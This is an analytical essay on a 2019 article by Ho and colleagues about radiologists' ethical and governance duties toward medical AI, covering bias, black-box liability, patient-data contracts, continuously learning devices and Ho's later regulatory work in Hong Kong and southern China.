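Some problems come from the software more than from what radiologists know. The PRAIM radiologists switched programs partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and because their notes didn't transfer well between viewers. This supports the article's call for AI tools that work with existing radiology systems. Ho and colleagues divide that job among hospital information officers, radiology leaders and individual radiologists.

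### Bias

The third duty is to recognise bias and help remove it. Bias can enter through a system's design, when the people who build or buy it don't share the priorities of the people who care for the patient. It can also enter through the data, when the patients in the training set differ from those the hospital treats.

Ho and colleagues take their best example, about brain injury, from a 2018 article by Danton Char and colleagues. If doctors always withdraw care from patients with a certain injury, a program that learns from their records may recommend withdrawal for every patient who has it. The records include no patients with the injury who continued to receive treatment, so the program cannot learn that some might have recovered. If doctors then follow its recommendation, more patients die after withdrawal, and the new records appear to confirm the rule.

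This kind of bias is hard to remove. Collecting records from more hospitals or ethnic groups won't help if doctors everywhere withdraw care. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal it either, because a program that predicts death for these patients will nearly always be right. Someone would need evidence from patients whose doctors continued treatment. Ho and colleagues use the example to show that software can absorb existing practice, but they don't explain how a clinician would discover or correct the error.

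Breast screening is easier to check because biopsies and later diagnoses show who had cancer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. They found no systematic differences between demographic groups. But when they ran the software on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the mix of images differed enough that they had to reset the score at which the software flagged a mammogram. A single radiologist would have struggled to notice this difference from daily work. Hospitals and manufacturers can compare results across thousands of patients, so they are better placed to carry out much of this duty.

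Radiologists can, however, watch for bias in their own use of the software. Brady and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's decision to a person's, which may get worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. Ho and colleagues worried about the opposite failure in mammography, where the reader dismisses a correct mark. PRAIM's software guards against automation bias in its alerts, because radiologists give their own opinion before they see one. But they see its "normal" tags before reading the mammogram. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with that tag and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert, and they still found 20 cancers among those tagged normal.

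### The black box and legal liability

The fourth duty concerns software whose output nobody can explain. Ho and colleagues argue that if the law judges a radiologist by the standards of the profession, the radiologist should be wary of relying on its recommendations. They also note that it may be unclear whether the radiologist or the manufacturer is responsible for a misdiagnosis, and they want professional bodies to work with regulators on this.

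Suppose a program reports whether a scan shows cancer, and a radiologist has to decide whether to agree. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm.

| Software's output | Radiologist's decision | Result for the patient | What the radiologist may have to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | Correct diagnosis | Nothing, because no harm follows |
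| Correct | Rejects it | Missed cancer or needless tests | Overruling advice that turned out to be right |
| Wrong | Follows it | Missed cancer or needless tests | Relying on advice that nobody could explain |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Correct diagnosis | Nothing, because no harm follows |

Ho and colleagues warn about radiologists following wrong outputs. But a radiologist who rejects a correct output may also harm the patient, and the software may have kept a record of the alert. General wariness therefore replaces one legal risk with another. If the radiologists in PRAIM had refused every alert because they couldn't see how the software produced it, they would have missed the 204 cancers they found by accepting some alerts.

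Ho and co-authors start from the premise that professional practice sets the standard of care. This could eventually undermine their advice, because if most radiologists come to use AI after trials like MASAI, a radiologist who ignores it may be the one who has to justify the decision.

The kind of output the radiologist has to judge also matters. A CAD mark points to a place on the image, so the radiologist can look there and form an opinion without knowing why the software chose it. That is much harder when the software bases a prediction on statistical patterns that match nothing a person can see. Ho and colleagues don't distinguish between these cases, and their warning is far more persuasive for the second.

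In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London made the best-known case against demanding explanations. London argues that medicine often relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London argues, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy.

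London's argument is convincing for mammography, where researchers can check the software's answers against later diagnoses. It works less well for the brain injury program, which would pass an accuracy test because doctors had already acted on the belief it learned. An explanation might at least show that the program was relying on past decisions to withdraw care. So the argument depends on testing the software against outcomes that past treatment decisions haven't distorted.

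Brady and colleagues take a position between the two. They consider explanations desirable, but where a model is hard to explain, they would ask for stronger evidence that it works, including tests at several centres and in conditions close to real use. This seems better than a general rule of wariness because it gives radiologists something to check. Athukorala, Ahmed and Nowrozy (2026), in *Ethical and Governance Challenges of AI in Medical Imaging and Diagnostics*, describe the tools meant to explain AI as inconsistent and lacking standards for clinical validation.

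It remains unsettled who pays when AI errors cause harm. Brady and colleagues write that the developer and the hospital that installed the system may be liable as well as the clinician. Athukorala and colleagues find that it is still hard to assign legal responsibility for such harm, and they recommend keeping records that let investigators trace a decision. Courts decide how to divide the damages, though a professional body can influence what counts as competent practice.

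### A social contract on patient data

For the fifth and most ambitious duty, Ho and colleagues want professional bodies to broker a "social contract" with policymakers, other interested groups and the public, because data protection law doesn't cover anonymised images. The contract would settle how much control society has over personal information, how far others may use it in the public interest, what safeguards apply, and how to share the benefits.

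If a hospital gives a company a million anonymised mammograms, the contract might cover whether patients can refuse, whether the company may use the images for purposes other than cancer detection, who checks that nobody can identify the women, and whether the health service gets a discount on the finished product. Ho and colleagues don't propose an answer to any of these questions.

The article also doesn't explain how the contract would come about, including who would speak for the public and whether AI companies would be parties. It offers no procedure for reaching an agreement, such as a vote or a citizens' panel, and no way to deal with people who disagree. Without a law or an enforceable licence behind it, the contract would be a statement of good intentions, and nothing would hold a company to its terms. The European Health Data Space deals with several of the same questions through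 binding legislation.

Professional bodies are not neutral either, since their members work in the departments that hold the images and may want to use them for research or sell access to them. Brady and colleagues list patients, healthcare providers and AI developers among those with competing interests in the data. They describe choosing between informed, opt-out and presumed consent as balancing benefit to society against the patient's autonomy.

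Researchers already must strike that balance without a general contract. In PRAIM, the screening sites told women about the use of AI, and a university ethics committee waived the requirement for their informed consent to the study. That arrangement may be reasonable for a low-risk study of an approved device, but a single committee made the decision, and it applied only to that study.

### What professional bodies have done

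Professional bodies had begun this work before Ho and colleagues wrote. The American College of Radiology had described common problems that AI might solve, the Royal College of Radiologists had issued a position statement, and the Canadian association had published broader recommendations. The joint ethics statement of 2019 went further on data, calling for codes of practice that would block the use of radiology data and algorithms for financial gain unless it also helped patients and the common good.

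The 2024 statement by Brady and colleagues comes from five societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It covers the first four duties in more practical detail than the 2019 article. For example, it tells developers to start from an unmet clinical need instead of the data they happen to have, and hospitals to check a tool's accuracy on their own patients and keep monitoring it for decline. It also acknowledges that radiologists with ties to AI companies may have conflicts of interest, which Ho and colleagues overlook. On patient data, it mostly lists competing considerations and doesn't propose terms for an agreement.

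The statement is guidance, so the societies don't penalize hospitals that ignore it. Courts might still treat it as evidence of good practice, and buyers could write its recommendations into their contracts. Athukorala and colleagues reviewed 156 sources published from 2018 to 2025 and found that ways to enforce ethical principles and to oversee AI once hospitals are using it were still comparatively underdeveloped.

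## Later citations and Ho's later work

Three systematic reviews of AI ethics in healthcare appeared after the 2019 article, and none cites it to support a claim. Ho kept working on the article's questions, but moved from radiology to insurance, software that keeps learning, and the regulation of medical AI in southern China.

### Who cited the article

The clearest later mention of the 2019 article is in an appendix to *The ethical issues of the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review by Karimian, Petelos and Evers (2022). They searched two medical databases for work published between 2010 and July 2020, found 2,166 records (1,703 without duplicates), and assessed 220 in full text. The article is number 98 in their *List of references for fulltext screenig*. It is not among the 18 papers in the final sample or in the review's own reference list.

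Karimian and colleagues don't explain their decision on each paper, but they report excluding 92 as not relevant, 58 as editorials or perspectives, 39 as review articles and 13 as workshop summaries or conference abstracts. They probably left out the 2019 article because *Clinical Radiology* published it as a review. They applied that rule unevenly, though, since the final 18 include five literature reviews and two papers they class as narrative essays. They also excluded Floridi's *Soft Ethics* and the article by Char and colleagues that supplied the brain injury example, so exclusion is weak evidence about a paper's quality.

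Karimian and colleagues cite a later paper by Ho, *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics in health insurance*, which he wrote with J. Ali and K. Caals in 2020. It is one of nine references for a sentence noting that several reviews had already discussed the ethics of medical AI. This is a passing citation, because the sentence would be just as true without it and uses none of the paper's arguments.

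There is even less evidence that the other two reviews covered the 2019 article. *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, by Morley, Machado and colleagues, began with about 147 papers and doesn't list the article among its references. *SHIFTing Artificial Intelligence to be Responsible in Healthcare*, by Siala and Wang (2022), reviewed 253 articles. Its main reference list doesn't include the 2019 article but has far fewer than 253 entries, so Siala and Wang may have reviewed the article without citing it.

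Both of these reviews do cite Char and colleagues, and Morley and colleagues also cite *Soft Ethics*. An article that collects no data is easy to skip, because someone who needs the brain injury example or the distinction between governance and regulation can cite the original source. But all three reviews are about ethics, and a lawyer or radiologist writing about device regulation would have had more reason to use the article.

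Some of the reviews' findings independently support the 2019 article's concerns. Only two of the 18 papers that Karimian and colleagues included explored what patients think, and one of those was a literature review about disabled people, so the article's call to bring lay people into the discussion was reasonable. Two papers offered developers a practical method for protecting privacy, but none offered a tool for testing whether a system was fair, avoided harm, respected patients' autonomy or could be explained.

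Morley and colleagues describe an attempt to involve the public that did not depend on radiologists. In early 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and its National Institute for Health Research held citizens' juries on AI. Two of the four scenarios concerned health: diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. In both, the jurors strongly preferred accuracy to explanation, though Morley and colleagues caution that people may feel differently about less urgent decisions. The jurors' preference weighs against Ho and colleagues' advice to be wary of software whose outputs can't be explained. The juries also show that a public body can convene the kind of discussion that Ho and colleagues wanted professional bodies to lead.

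### From radiologists to insurers and states

Ho worked at the University of Hong Kong after leaving Singapore. The university's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law lists more than a dozen of his post-2019 publications on its *AI & Digital Health* page. The list gives titles and venues, which show his topics but not his conclusions.

None of the later titles mentions radiology. The later paper closest to the 2019 article appeared in *Seminars in Nephrology* in 2021 and calls for "an ethics and governance action plan" for AI in kidney medicine. Both address a single medical specialty, while most of the other later titles concern regulation, research ethics or public health.

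The vocabulary also changed. The 2019 article treated ethics and regulation as indistinguishable from governance. The title of a 2020 article by Ho in the *American Journal of Bioethics* refers to "complementing ethical considerations with regulatory governance", which at least separates the two. "Regulatory governance" then appears in the titles of a 2021 chapter, a 2022 research grant and a 2023 article. This wording is more useful because it lets a reader ask whether a duty comes from law or professional ethics.

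The 2020 paper on health insurance also addresses trustworthiness, but in a setting where the remedy from the 2019 paper fits badly. A radiologist can overrule a program that misreads a scan, but when an insurer uses software to decide which patients get extra help, there may be no clinician between the software and the patient, and the insurer doesn't owe the patient a doctor's fiduciary duty.

Siala and Wang recount a well-known American case in which an algorithm used patients' past health spending to predict how much care they would need. At the same level of illness, Black patients spent on average $1,100 to $1,800 less per year than White patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Even perfectly accurate spending figures would have led to an unfair result, because spending was the wrong measure of need. A college of radiologists has no obvious way to find or correct such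 an error, but a regulator with access to the insurer's data might be able to.

In 2023 Ho published *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences*. The right to science is part of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The 2019 article mentioned human rights only briefly, as one of the values a good AI society should be based on, and relied on a social contract to settle how the benefits of health data are shared. A treaty right is a firmer starting point than a contract not yet negotiated, because the treaty already binds the states that joined it. But the right is too broad to settle whether a hospital may give a particular company its scans.

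### Software that keeps learning

In their 2019 article, Ho and colleagues warned that rapidly changing devices would test the limits of existing governance. In the conclusion, they also looked forward to a "dynamic, adaptive, and active learning healthcare system", but they did not explain how regulators could control such devices while clinicians helped to build a health system that depends on change. They saw a related difficulty in cybersecurity, where American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain risks from their devices, but noted only that the FDA had promised further work.

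Ho returned to the problem in "When learning is continuous", a 2021 chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Health Research Regulation*. The chapter's full title connects learning software with the boundary between research and treatment, which the 2019 article did not do.

Morley and colleagues trace that boundary to the 1970s, when an American national commission on the protection of human subjects sharply separated research from ordinary practice. Unlike treatment, which is for the patient's own benefit, research is meant to produce knowledge that helps other people, so it normally needs a written protocol, approval from an ethics committee and the participant's consent. In a learning health system, the same encounter can serve both purposes.

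IDx-DR is locked, but suppose a version of it kept learning from specialists' diagnoses of the patients it referred. At the error rates and prevalence published for its trial, it would refer 279 of every 1,000 patients, and the specialists would find that 71 of them did not have the disease. The software could learn from those 71 mistakes, but not from the 30 patients whose disease it missed, because no specialist would examine them. If it were corrected only for referring too many people, it would tend to refer fewer and would probably miss more disease.

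The clinic could reduce this bias by also sending some patients with negative results to a specialist. If it picked one in ten at random, about 72 people would have the extra examination and about three of them would turn out to have the disease. Three cases are too few to improve the software much, so the developer would have to combine results from many clinics.

It isn't obvious whether those 72 examinations would be treatment or research. They could help the patients, who are supposed to have regular eye examinations anyway, but the clinic would have chosen them at random to improve the software. If the clinic called this quality control, it might never ask an ethics committee, and if it called it research, it would probably need approval and might need consent. The burden on each patient is the same either way, which is a good reason to base the safeguards on the risk rather than on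 what the clinic calls the examinations.

The same device poses a different problem for regulators. Siala and Wang describe an FDA requirement that developers submit software for review when a significant change affects its safety or effectiveness. A learning program might never make a single change that large. If each monthly update altered the result for 0.5% of patients, no update would look important, but after a year the program could give different results for up to 6% of patients.

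One way to deal with this is to compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved, instead of with last month's. The developer would need a fixed set of test images that the software never learns from. The 2019 article makes a similar point about testing in general, saying that the images used to validate a program should not overlap with those used to test it. But a fixed set becomes outdated as cameras and patients change, so someone has to decide when to replace it.

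Such checks matter more for software than for a doctor who picks up a bad habit. Morley and colleagues point out that a faulty algorithm can give the same wrong diagnosis to hundreds or thousands of people, while a clinician's mistake may be corrected after one patient. A bad update could reach every clinic at once. The change control plans that American law now allows do little for a program that learns freely, because they cover only changes described in advance.

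If a learning device is partly a research project, ethics committees have a role that the 2019 article did not give them. They are used to asking who bears a risk and who benefits, but most review a study before it starts and are poorly placed to check monthly updates to a device. In 2022, Ho co-wrote an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics* on "scaling up the research ethics framework" for machine learning in healthcare.

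### Hong Kong and southern China

Much of Ho's later work is about Asia, whose laws the 2019 article left out. It deals especially with the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in the mainland province of Guangdong). In 2022 Hong Kong's Research Grants Council funded a project on regulating medical AI in the area. Gilberto Leung led the project, and Ho was one of five co-investigators.

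Two of Ho's publications are about the region. A 2024 chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* covers "convergence" in how the region's authorities regulate AI software as a medical device. An article in *Policy Studies*, subtitled "regulatory rule of law and AI sovereignty", covers the governance of medical AI in the region. The centre dates the article 2025, while Monash University places it in a 2026 issue. "AI sovereignty" usually means a state's control over the AI systems, data and computing facilities it depends on, which the 2019 article did not cover.

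The region is a good test case for the problem Matthew Scherer called diffuseness, in which the people who build an AI system are spread across jurisdictions. Hong Kong and Macao belong to China but have their own legal systems, so developers can be a short distance apart and still work under different laws. For example, a company in Shenzhen might train eye-screening software on photographs from Hong Kong clinics and sell it to a hospital in Macao. Hong Kong's privacy law would govern the release of the photographs, mainland law would apply to how the company used them, and Macao's authorities would decide whether the hospital could use the product.

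If the three systems converged, the company would not have to prove the same thing three times, but one authority's mistake could spread to the others. Software that keeps learning makes agreement harder, because if one authority accepted an update and another refused it, hospitals a few miles apart would use different versions of the same product.

Morley and colleagues report that mainland China has detailed rules on the security and confidentiality of health data, partly so that large medical datasets can serve as a national resource for developing algorithms. Where a government already treats the data this way, professional bodies are much less able to broker the social contract that the 2019 article proposed.

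Another reason to study regulation in Asia is medical. Morley and colleagues cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that was widely used in Chinese hospitals but trained mainly on Western data, and that gave poorer results for Chinese patients than for Western ones. The 2019 article warned about unrepresentative training data but did not apply the warning to regulators deciding whether to accept another country's approval. An authority in Hong Kong that relied on an American or European trial would need to know whether the software works equally well on local patients and equipment.

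Ho continued to work on Western law. In 2024 he co-wrote "How the EU AI act seeks to establish an epistemic environment of trust" for *Asian Bioethics Review*, and he was a co-investigator on a Canadian grant about regulating AI in healthcare. The article's title presents creating conditions for trust as an aim of the statute. In 2019 Ho and colleagues had argued that formal rules could not secure trust without professional leadership. The two positions are compatible, since a law can be intended to achieve something it can't achieve alone, but the starting point shifted from the profession in the 2019 article to the law in the 2024 title.
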